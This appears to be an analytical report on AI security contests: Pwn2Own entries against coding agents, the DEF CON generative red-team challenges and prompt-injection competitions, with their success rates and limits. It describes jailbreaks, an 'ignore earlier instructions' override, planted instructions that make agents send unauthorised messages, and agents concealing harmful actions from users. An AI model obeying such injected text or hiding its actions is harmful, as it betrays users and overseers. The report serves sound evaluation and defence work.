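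This diagnosis is an informed opinion about 11 entries. Trend Micro's author took part in the disclosures for some of the AI products and so had seen details that outsiders had not, but could not publish them and wrote only that the problems "seem to stem from similar sources". The opinion fits the Codex results better than the argument in Security Affairs that the weakness must be broad because each Codex exploit used a different technique. According to Trend Micro, most of the Codex flaws counted as separate, but they resembled one another and the general idea behind them was already known. Several separate mistakes of one kind suggest a design problem, which the maker will not solve by patching the mistakes one at a time.

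### Ireland, October 2026

Five months later the contest moved to Cork, and the organiser brought back many of the AI targets. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports that contestants disclosed 98 zero-days there. That figure covers seven categories, including phones, printers and smart home devices, so it should not be presented as a count of zero-days in AI products.

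The Zero Day Initiative had meanwhile rewritten its rules for coding agents, closely following the Berlin diagnosis. Features of the underlying developer tools, such as Git's automatic scripts, no longer counted as flaws. Contestants could still use them as a step in an attack, but had to find a separate flaw in the agent itself. Prompts that pushed the model into malicious actions were also out of scope, and any prompt in an entry was supposed to work regardless of which model the agent used. The Zero Day Initiative offered only Claude Code and Codex as targets, both on Windows.

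The rules also defined the situations in which an attack could take place. In one, the agent was already working in a trusted folder, and the contestant could give it only ordinary, harmless requests within a single session. In another, the agent started in a contestant's repository that nobody had marked as trusted, and the exploit had to work before the agent asked whether to trust the repository or while that prompt was still on the screen. A similar scenario covered opening a project in the agent's graphical version. The organiser could approve other routes, such as web content, case by case.

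These changes make an October win easier to interpret. In the untrusted-folder scenario, nobody can blame the result on the user, who has approved nothing, or on a model that is easy to trick. The changes also narrow the test. An attack through a developer tool's intended features can do the victim as much damage as one that exploits a flaw in the agent, but since October it has also needed such a flaw to win. If contestants break fewer coding agents under these rules than they did in Berlin, that will not show that coding agents have become safer.

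Even so, Ikotas Labs exploited Codex again with a single argument injection flaw, in which text from an attacker becomes an extra option on a command that the program runs, Muncaster reported. The company had also won against Codex in Berlin, with a different class of flaw. On the same day as the argument injection win, Taisic Yun of Xint used two flaws to take remote control of LiteLLM, and a team from VinSOC chained five to break the Oracle database that had not been broken in May. Ikotas Labs later compromised the Oracle database as well, according to Antipov's *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн* (2026). The organiser had turned on logins for the databases and servers wherever they were available, and contestants had to get past them, so the wins apply to systems with some protection as well as to those left open on the internet.

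The number of flaws in a chain gives a rough idea of how many barriers the attacker had to get past. VinSOC needed five flaws for Oracle's database, and in Berlin Orange Tsai of DEVCORE needed four to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser. Each Codex exploit with a reported count used only one. Some of that difference exists because developers give an agent access to files and commands that no website gets. But it also suggests that browser makers have put up more barriers.

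### What a win leaves untested

Pwn2Own's biggest omission is the model itself. An agent whose model followed every hidden instruction could still go unexploited there if no contestant broke its ordinary software. Measuring how often a model follows such instructions requires an experiment that counts attempts, such as the one Dziemian and colleagues ran.

A win also assumes that the victim has already encountered the malicious content. In a real attack, someone has to get a developer to open the malicious repository, and the contest does not measure how difficult this is. It might be difficult if the repository is a folder emailed by a stranger, but easy if it is a popular project that the attacker has managed to tamper with.

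Pwn2Own also has no defenders watching the network for odd behaviour, and the organiser gives no points for staying hidden. A default installation of Windows does include some protection against malicious software, and Trend Micro reports that some teams used AI to disguise their attacks from such products. But many companies would have a chance to notice an intruder after the first program ran. Some would also have limited the damage, for example by running coding agents on machines that hold no passwords worth stealing. Winning in ten minutes at Pwn2Own doesn't show whether an exploit would achieve little or everything against these companies.

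The organiser made one attempt to test what happens after someone breaks into a product with AI built into it. The Berlin rules offered a $50,000 bonus to contestants who took over one of Microsoft's Office programs and then made Copilot, the AI assistant connected to it, either leak the victim's data or carry out two unauthorised actions, such as sending emails in the victim's name. A successful attempt would have been good evidence of how much worse an AI assistant can make an ordinary intrusion, but the results from the three days list no entries against Office.

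## What did the DEF CON generative AI red-teaming challenges find?

AI Village helped run two Generative Red Team challenges at DEF CON, in August 2023 and August 2024. Both tested the behaviour of the model itself, which Pwn2Own mostly leaves out. In 2023 participants got thousands of bad answers out of language models, but the organisers later conceded that none had revealed an unknown flaw. In 2024 fewer participants attacked a single model, and some of their reports led its maker to change the model's published description.

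### Fifty minutes at a laptop

In 2023, participants had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of 21 tasks as they could, according to Business Wire. The organisers based the tasks on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out principles on issues such as privacy and discrimination. One task was to get a model to do a sum wrongly, and another was to get it to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep hidden. Participants who thought they had completed a task submitted the conversation, and independent judges reviewed submissions and awarded points. The winner, a Stanford student called Cody Ho, submitted 24 conversations, 21 of which scored points.

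The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations containing 164,208 messages, including the models' replies, which the press release rounded up to "more than 165,000" messages. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42.3%, although the slides give 45.39%. The higher figure would fit if the judges had not yet graded about 430 submissions, but the slides don't explain it.

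The organisers published a fuller transparency report in 2024. The conversation counts in the table come from the slides, and the success rates come from that report, as cited by the news site ITPro Today.

| Task | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a geographic landmark | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a credit card number, or grant administrator rights (two tasks) | 3,728 | More than half |
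| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These percentages measure how often judges accepted participants' submissions. When a participant claimed to have obtained a wrong sum, the judges agreed 76% of the time, which doesn't mean that the chatbots got 76% of sums wrong. Only about a third of conversations led to a submission, so participants didn't submit most of their failed attempts. If every conversation counts as an attempt, the overall success rate falls from 42% to about 15%.

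The low percentages are ambiguous too. Perhaps the models were good at refusing to excuse human rights violations, or participants and judges disagreed about what counted as an excuse. The tasks at the bottom of the table required a moral judgement, unlike checking a sum. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant who got a model to generate the claim that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought this only described the profession's value to society, but Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, thought it meant that some people are more valuable than others. A 24% success rate partly reflects how the judges resolved such disagreements.

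### Few of the successes were security breaches

Most of the 21 tasks tested accuracy, bias or manners, and the threat model had no obvious attacker. A wrong sum, for example, can do harm if somebody relies on it, but the person who gets a chatbot to produce it gains no access to anything and takes nothing from anyone else.

The two tasks in the table's third row were the most closely related to security and made up about a fifth of all conversations. In one, the model played a systems administrator at an imaginary company, and the participant had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. No real company's network was compromised, but participants' successes are still a good reason not to let a model guard secrets or grant permissions by itself.

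The more useful findings concern failures that people can cause without attacking the model. ITPro Today reported that participants did best when they began from a false premise. One asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of ore. By contrast, the well-known trick of telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 tries. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the transparency report's summary, which says that people who share their opinions and personal details with a chatbot may unintentionally push it into agreeing with them.

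Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe. This is reasonable for misinformation, but the results don't show that jailbreaks were a minor problem, because participants had less than an hour and typed their attacks by hand. CyberScoop noted that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had recently got past the defences of advanced models by adding certain strings of characters to a request. ITPro Today reported that the chatbots mostly resisted famous role-play tricks, whereas the report's summary lists role play among the most successful strategies. Both could be true if developers had trained their models against the famous versions but not against the general method.

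The results cannot be used to rank the eight companies' models. Participants did not know which model they were talking to, and the published conversations do not include company names. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra filters, so a pooled success rate does not describe any of them. If half the conversations went to a model that fails 10% of the time and half to one that fails 80%, the pooled rate would be 45%, and it would change if the organisers sent more people to one of the models.

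The companies had influence over what was published. Sven Cattell, AI Village's founder, told CyberScoop that the agreements with them were "more constraining than I'd like", and CyberScoop expected comparisons between models to be off limits. Employees of Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models, co-wrote the transparency report, though its authors described their analysis as independent.

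The 2023 format "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws", AI Village wrote two years later in *Generative Red Team 3*, the announcement of its third challenge.

### Attacking the model card

For 2024, AI Village changed what participants had to prove. A company can dismiss a single bad answer as a fluke, because nobody expects a language model to be right every time. The judges noted in AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, an attacker needs only 100 guesses on average to find a failure. A single failure is therefore almost no evidence that the system is worse than its maker claims.

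The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. Participants received a model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs, and behaviour counted as a flaw if it contradicted the card. This largely avoided the argument about doctors, because the judges could compare an answer with what the maker had promised instead of deciding whether it was bad in general. They still had to decide what counted as harmful when the maker had promised in the card to block harmful answers.

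Participants wrote reports that contained their prompts, the model's outputs and an argument that these showed a flaw. A panel from the Allen Institute and the safety organisation UL Research Institutes acted as the vendor and judged whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and violated the documentation. Participants who disagreed with a rejection could appeal to independent experts. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) counted 495 participants, 200 reports and $7,400 in prizes. DEF CON later gave the prize total as $7,850, shared by 48 people.

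A report needed many prompts to challenge a claim about a rate, such as the card's claim that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Suppose a participant tries 20 such questions and the model answers four. If the true refusal rate were 95% and the questions were independent, the model would answer four or more only about 1.6% of the time, so the claim would look doubtful.

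But the 20 questions would have to be a fair sample. A participant who tried 200 questions and reported the worst 20 would have shown very little. To prevent this, the organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, and the panel's spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET researcher who took part, later raised a problem that remains even with honest sampling. He asked whether the card should change if the model refuses only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people, since the 95% claim could still be true on average.

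Most people ignored all this at first and submitted single jailbreaks. After half a day, the panel raised the main prize, for reports that required a change to the card, from $50 to $500. It also added a $50 prize for single prompts that worked. It soon paid more than 20 of these small prizes, mostly for jailbreaks, which people could produce in bulk. The panel then stopped accepting jailbreaks for the small prize. This annoyed a security engineer who had relied on them, but he went on to find more systematic ways past the filter. He earned $2,350 in total.

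The organisers also began to require reports in English, because the judges had trouble with Japanese and Korean. The rule was probably unavoidable over a weekend, but it excluded multilingual failures, which had their own task in 2023.

The jailbreaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the organisers discovered during the event that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When the filter flagged a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than replacing the answer with a refusal. McGregor and colleagues found that many reports directly or indirectly reflected this arrangement. These attacks worked on the system at the event, but some might have failed if the same model and filter had been connected more strictly. Customers of commercial AI products have a similar problem, because they often can't see how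 the parts are connected either.

### A winning report

Shea-Blymyer won the grand prize for the best single submission. His first, smaller prize was for a jailbreak that switched between languages. He then asked an organiser how a vulnerability differed from a flaw, and realised that he was supposed to attack the model card as well as the model.

He noticed that the model card did not mention legal advice, and he remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble for using ChatGPT for legal research. So he asked OLMo for help with laws that did not exist, and it summarised them as if they did. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The panel replied that the report was promising but needed 20 different prompts, so he wrote another 12. The finished report showed that the model did not refuse to give legal advice, could give wrong advice, and would invent the contents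 of a fictitious legal document. The Allen Institute added a warning to the card that OLMo may accidentally give professional advice and does not replace a qualified professional.

Together, the 20 prompts and their measured success rates supported a general claim that the model was unsuitable for a whole type of use. A company can act on that more easily than on a transcript of one strange conversation. The individual answers were unremarkable, and participants had already held 435 conversations about false or invented laws in 2023.

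Still, the organisers had made this flaw easy to find. They deliberately wrote a card with few details and some claims that no model could meet. In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel had suggested looking for a hazardous use, such as medical advice, as the easiest approach. McGregor and colleagues also mention that other Allen Institute documentation, which participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice. The model did fail by inventing laws, but the organisers had partly created the gap in the documentation themselves.

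The remedy changed the documentation but not the model. McGregor and colleagues write that this substantially reduces the likelihood of similar harm by responsible users. That seems optimistic, because a lawyer who files a brief without checking whether its cases exist is unlikely to have read the model card.

### DEF CON in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 event gave AI Village a new concern about the tests behind the model card. The organisers had assumed these tests were accurate, but found that faulty ones could give false assurance about the model. For example, if a test of toxic questions leaves out most kinds of toxic question, a model can match the claims on its card and still behave badly.

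In 2025, AI Village said that "AI red teaming is broken" and planned a third challenge, in which participants would look for errors and gaps in the tests themselves. It first advertised the challenge as a hackathon at that year's DEF CON, then announced that it would run online "in about a month". The AI Village programme page still shows that announcement and lists no results.

Other AI contests at DEF CON that year were small or had a different purpose. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33 Prizes* offered a total of $1,000 for breaking AI systems, in categories such as the most elegant exploit. *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33* (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025) describes a contest Google and Airbus ran on using AI in security work.

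AI Village's 2026 programme had no Generative Red Team. Entrants in its main contest, HalCTF, built AI agents that attacked targets in sandboxes, so the contest tested AI as an attacker. Talks and 34 poster presentations, many of them about agents, covered AI systems as targets. Researchers presented prompt injections that arrived through phone calls, Slack messages and product descriptions, and one session was about fooling coding agents. A researcher's demonstration on a named product is better evidence of a particular flaw than thousands of conversations with unnamed chatbots. But such demonstrations can't replace the chance that the 2023 event gave people outside the profession to take part.

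### The "security theatre" dispute

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including the 2023 DEF CON challenge, and 104 research papers. They applied the term "security theatre" (measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer) only to companies and officials using a vague idea of red-teaming to answer every concern about safety. They also found that testers in all six exercises had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss.

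One of their criticisms is that crowds with little time concentrate on whatever is easy to break. They write that people at live events could complete only a single task, which does not match the organisers' description of the 2023 event. But the number of conversations per task in 2023 supports the broader criticism. The credit card task had 2,350 and the task about inconsistent treatment of minority groups had 191, so the event produced far less evidence about the second problem.

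Feffer and colleagues also argue that researchers spend too much effort on harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, compared with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with the first kind of harm and 19 only with the second. The argument over the value of doctors clearly concerns the first kind. When testers found problems, outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with them, and none of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model.

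The harshest criticism came from DEF CON itself, which published a *Hackers' Almanack* for policymakers in February 2025 with a section headed "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reported that the almanack came out as government leaders and AI executives were gathering in Paris to discuss AI safety. Cattell, the section's main contributor, had helped run both challenges. He argued that nobody can properly red-team a model in public unless its documentation describes what the model is supposed to do.

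Cattell and Feffer's group agree that testers need a definition of failure before they start, but they propose different remedies. Feffer and colleagues wrote questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which version they are testing and who must fix what they find. Cattell wants permanent programmes through which anyone can report a flaw. He points to medical devices, whose makers face fairly loose requirements for testing before release but detailed ones for handling reports afterwards. He thinks the aim should be to make attacks expensive and short-lived, because they can't be prevented entirely. That is a sensible aim if David C is right that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection.

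There is also some agreement that "red-teaming" is the wrong name. In a talk listed by the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Cattell said that bias testing and stopping models from saying bad things are not really red-teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes, Feffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of the older practice in computer security. In that practice a red team imitates an adversary, but most of the 2023 tasks had no adversary to imitate.

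The organisers have three main replies. First, Chowdhury argues that public events bring in a more diverse group than professional red teams do, and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company cannot test at that scale internally. Some findings from the 2023 event support this. A German-speaking student found that models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English. The leader of a Tulsa arts organisation asked about an early Oklahoma politician, which a team of security professionals might never have done, and got a flattering account that left out his part in racist laws. The 2024 event is weaker support, because most of its reports described attacks on the content filter. McGregor and colleagues suspect that their panel coped with all 200 reports partly because the hackers had similar experience.

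Another reply is that the events were meant to teach. Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury wrote in *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, before the 2023 event, that they had built it to increase the number of people who can evaluate language models. By that standard it matters less that nobody found an unknown flaw. The *Almanack* adds that the top earner in 2024 had never heard of model evaluations before the event. This is a fair defence of the events as training, but anyone who makes it can't also claim that they were safety tests, and officials and companies should not cite them as such.

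The organisers also point to their open data. They released the 2023 conversations to researchers and promised to publish every prompt, response, report and appeal from 2024. This is an advantage over private testing, since only half of the six exercises Feffer reviewed led to published examples of harmful behaviour. However, the 2023 data is less useful because it omits company names, and AI Village has acknowledged that companies found the results of both events hard to use at scale.

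On balance, "theatre" is a fair word for presenting the 2023 event as evidence that eight companies' models were safe. The word fits the 2024 event much less well, because the model's maker published specific claims that outsiders could prove false, and some outsiders did so.

### Standard reports and permission to test

For a weekend at DEF CON, outside testers had permission to attack a model, and someone had to read what they found. Several researchers want to make both arrangements permanent. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and others, calls for standard reports of AI flaws and legal protection for the people who look for them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends much the same, along with coordination centres that would pass each report to every developer it concerns. Sharing reports matters because an attack that works on one company's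 model often works on others.

The legal protection, called safe harbour, is a commitment not to punish testers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Without it, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to study it may be breaking the company's terms of service, and possibly a computer misuse law. McGregor and colleagues point out that hackers and software companies took decades to build a working relationship. They want safe harbour to cover independent testing of language models even where a company has no reporting programme.

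A company can promise not to sue testers, but it can't exempt them from criminal law. Sexual images of children are the hardest case, because possessing them can be a crime whatever the reason. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found only one that gave testers guidance on such material.

Their survey also found that the existing reporting systems are far from standardised. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form for security researchers had seven fields, and the one from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Most systems recorded which model was involved but not the other details a developer needs, such as the version and whether the tester had used the website or another company's product. Many AI researchers did not know about the companies' reporting channels, and anyone who found an attack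 that worked on several models had to fill in a different form for each company.

FLARE-AI is the group's reporting system, which turns one set of answers into a standard report and can send it to several organisations at once. The group consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations in the summer of 2025, and developed the system with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and bodies that already coordinate fixes for software flaws. By the time the paper appeared, some recipients had committed to accepting reports and an early demo was online. This is decent progress for a year, though acting on reports is much harder than agreeing to receive them.

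A shared form may not settle what counts as a flaw. FLARE-AI's definition includes behaviour that violates an "explicit or implicit policy". The 2024 panel could reject a report because it contradicted nothing on the model card. Implicit policies, however, are unwritten, so two companies could receive the same report about doctors and reach opposite conclusions. The form has only six required fields because testers are more likely to finish a short one. That should bring in more reports, and many will probably be single jailbreaks like those the panel spent its first day sending back.

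## What do mass prize competitions against models and agents measure?

Online prize competitions run for weeks rather than a weekend, and the organisers' software logs every attempt. This lets them publish success rates for named models, which neither DEF CON challenge did. Each rate shows how often one crowd of contestants beat one set-up, under the organisers' definition of a win. The same competition can produce a rate of 3% or 100%, depending on what the organisers divide by.

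### The main competitions

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, mention an early competition, HackAPrompt (2023), in which contestants only had to make a model drop its task and print something else. In their own competition, which Microsoft researchers helped to organise between December 2024 and April 2025, the target was a simulated email assistant that could also send messages. Contestants emailed the assistant's imaginary user, and won if the assistant then sent an unauthorised message to a set address while summarising the inbox or answering a question about it.

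Contestants knew which defences they faced, but not every detail of them, and they could not see the assistant's replies. The defences included a classifier for suspicious text, a second language model that checked each email, and a detector that monitored the assistant's internal activity for signs that it had changed task. Software counted a submission as successful only if the email reached the assistant, got past the defences and triggered exactly the right message.

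Of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase, some 3,000 (0.8%) met every condition. Another 21,400 triggered the right message, but a defence flagged the email. The defences therefore caught about seven in eight of the attacks that fooled the model, and without them the success rate would have been about 6.6%. Attackers also seem to face a trade-off between manipulating the assistant and avoiding detection. The assistant tried to send a message in response to 19% of the emails that the defences caught, but only 4% of those they missed.

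Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a larger competition with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes 44 scenarios in which agents had simulated tools and written rules. One agent, a medical clerk, could look up the records of 100 patients but had orders to open only the current user's. Contestants could talk to an agent directly or plant instructions in material it read. An automated system judged the attempts, and experts from the institute could settle appeals.

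Gray Swan followed this in late 2025 with the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the source of Dziemian and colleagues' figures. Contestants could only plant instructions, and in nearly every scenario they also had to keep the user from noticing. The organisers asked developers who normally run filters in front of their models to switch those filters off.

| | LLMail-Inject | 2025 agent competition | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
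|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Simulated email assistant, two models | 44 simulated scenarios, 22 models | 41 simulated scenarios, 13 models |
| Defences | Several, disclosed to contestants | Model's training and written rules | Model's training, with filters off |
| Judge | Software check | Automated judge, with human appeals | Software check and automated judge |
| Participants | 839 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
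| Attempts | 461,640 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes per attempt | 0.8% (first phase) | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Attacks worked on other models | Yes, including later ones | Yes, including later ones | Yes, but rarely from weak models to strong ones |

The similarity between 3.4% and 3.2% is probably a coincidence. The Arena used newer models, excluded direct attacks and usually required concealment, so the two figures can't show whether agents became safer in between.

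### Several success rates from the same data

Three different success rates for the 2025 agent competition are all correct, because each is calculated differently. The 3.4% is 62,000 successes divided by 1.8 million attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* instead reports 12.7%, because it divides by user sessions, which could evidently include several attempts each. It also reports 100%, because contestants eventually got every model to show every kind of misbehaviour on the list.

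The success rate per attempt gives a rough idea of how much work an attack takes. The success rate per scenario is closer to showing whether any attack works at all, since a scenario counts as broken after one success, even among thousands of failures. The second rate can only go up as more people join, so a competition with 2,000 contestants will tend to report a higher rate than one with 20, even against the same model.

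The choice of measure also affects how far apart two models seem. In the Arena, contestants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, a 17-fold difference. But they broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the main waves and Opus in 13, less than a threefold difference.

Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer a rate per team, which is the number of teams that solved a challenge divided by the number that tried it. They argue that the rate per attempt mixes up how hard a challenge is with how much effort went into developing an attack. A team that fails 499 times and then finds a reliable method has beaten the system, but its success rate per attempt is 0.2%.

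When contestants had to make an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini leak a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried got past the text classifier and 17% got past all the defences combined. A reader who saw only the 0.8% success rate for the whole first phase might wrongly think that the assistant was nearly safe.

The rate per team has its own bias, because teams chose which challenges to attempt, and stronger teams may have persisted with the harder ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted how many submissions a successful team made before its first win. The average was 89 against the classifier and 506 against the second language model. These averages understate the difficulty because they exclude teams that gave up. However, the spread was so wide that a typical successful team may have needed far fewer attempts than the average.

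How a competition defines a win can affect its results as much as the choice of denominator. In the Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it well enough to satisfy the judge in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 took the action in roughly 2% of attempts and concealed it in about a quarter of those. The Arena counted only concealed actions as wins, which produced a 17-fold gap between the two models. Counting every harmful action would have reduced the gap to about eightfold. That count is arguably better for an agent that can delete files or send money, because the user suffers the loss whether or not the agent conceals the action.

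### Two hundred attempts at 0.5%

The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, converts a success rate per attempt into the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. For Opus 4.5, *p* was 0.5%, so 200 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.995^200, or about 37%, leaving about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The chance is roughly the same whenever the number of attempts is one divided by the success rate, so an attacker would need only 100 attempts against a model with a 1% rate.

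Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed the effect of repetition without using any attack. They gave Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in plain words. The model complied with none of them when asked once. When they repeated each request 100 times, one automated evaluator flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

But the 63% figure is right only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and in a competition they are neither. Some scenarios are much harder than others, and contestants never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37. Suppose for simplicity that they spread their attempts evenly and that the true success rate in those 24 is zero. The rate in the other 13 must then be about 1.4%. Two hundred attempts would have about a 94% chance of at least one success in each of the 13 and no chance in the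 24, so the chance in a scenario picked at random is about 33%. An attacker who knows which scenarios are weak would choose one of those and have a much better chance than 63%.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed the same effect in Llama 2. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts, under many settings. Over most of the range, making the answers more random left the average success rate per attempt at about 20%, but it increased the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts, because the successes became less concentrated in a few easy prompts. Two systems with the same success rate per attempt can therefore differ greatly in how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

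Contestants also copy themselves and one another. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed counted as a new attempt. They later found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one contestant that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If one copy of an attack fails, the others will often fail for the same reason, so 200 copies give an attacker far fewer than 200 independent chances. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, likewise warns that a larger collection of attacks may hide repeats of the same one. He also reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

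Contestants can learn from failed attempts more easily than some real attackers can. Arena contestants saw how the agent responded and could revise an attack before submitting it, so a contestant's hundredth attempt was probably better than the first. Someone who hides instructions on a web page may never find out what an agent did with them. The email competition also had no penalty for failure, whereas a company might block an attacker after a few clumsy attempts.

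Some of these effects would raise the number of attempts a real attacker needs, and others would lower it. Nobody has enough data to calculate their combined effect for a real product, so the formula can't predict that number.

### Do the rankings of models hold up?

NIST, whose AI centre contributed to the Arena study, calls competitions a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. Dziemian and colleagues are more cautious about their absolute rates, but they think the ranking of the models reflects real differences between them, even though contestants' effort was uneven.

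The evidence for the ranking of models is decent. The order stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and attacks were not clearly more successful against models that attracted more attackers. The replays of successful attacks are better evidence, because every model that could process images was tested on the same 2,679 attacks, so effort did not differ between models once the attacks were chosen. Opus 4.5 again did best, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding against it, and the rest of the Claude family, Grok 4 and the GPT models again did better than most.

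The bottom of the ranking was less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the competition by a wide margin, but in the replays 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Nova 1 Premier. Most of the replayed attacks came from contests against the weaker models, so the replays aren't a neutral test either, and the results don't establish which model was weakest.

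A similar number of attackers doesn't guarantee similar skill. A few strong contestants accounted for a disproportionate share of the Arena's results, so even if two models each had 150 attackers, the best ten could have focused much more on one than the other.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which more than 500 people attacked agents in pairs of challenges, one with a defence and one without. Contestants did not know that a defence might be present. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that blocks suspicious text is very unlikely to make the same attack more effective. More likely, different people attempted the two challenges, or they tried the second after learning from the first. If so, the mix of contestants and their experience can change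 a success rate by a factor of two or more, which is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models in the Arena.

Models added late in a competition face contestants who have had time to practise. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 late in the 2025 competition, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. GPT-5.1 joined the Arena only for the final wave.

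The judge can distort a ranking too. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected observed success rate is the true success rate multiplied by the share of successes the judge correctly labels, plus the true failure rate multiplied by the share of failures it mislabels as successes. These mislabelled failures matter most for strong models, because nearly all attacks on them fail. Suppose the judge correctly labels every success but mislabels one failure in 200. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would appear to have a rate of about 1%, and one with a true rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of about 5.5%. The second model would look only about five and a half times as vulnerable as the first, although it is ten times as vulnerable.

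The Arena reduced this risk because, in most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had actually taken the action. Judging text alone is much harder. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages for which models have little training data, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored the attacks as 96% successful. A stricter judge, which considered whether the answer was specific and convincing, scored them at 2.7%, which moved them from first of eight methods to last. One of the models had often just translated the request back into English, which contained no refusal but was harmless.

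Model settings also affect the results. The Arena's organisers turned off "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, for most models but left it on for three of the 13. Replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without it. A difference this small could still reorder models with similar scores.

A system can also achieve a low attack success rate by being less useful, which the rankings don't show. An agent that refuses every request can't be hijacked. The organisers of the 2025 competition tried to find over-refusal, and Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* page lists $10,000 in prizes for examples of it. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one commercial filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Before choosing the system with the lowest attack success rate, a buyer would want to know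 how many ordinary tasks it still completes.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. In the Arena's replays, 16% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor. After that single release, a buyer who had ruled out Google's models because of the original ranking would have been relying on a largely outdated result.

### Attacks that work on other models

Each of the three main competitions produced attacks that also worked on models the contestants had not targeted. In the Arena, this depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The study replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

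Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the strongest models exploit fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that a strong model resists weak attacks, so the attacks that succeed against it tend to work on other models too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same pattern and proposes measuring an attack's strength by how well it transfers to other models. Both explanations may be true, and 44 attacks are too few to distinguish between them.

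The same study turned 4,700 of its contestants' attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. With a single query, attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers had selected attacks that had already worked on at least one model. They measure how vulnerable a model is to proven attacks, whereas the rates from the live competition also include contestants' failed attempts.

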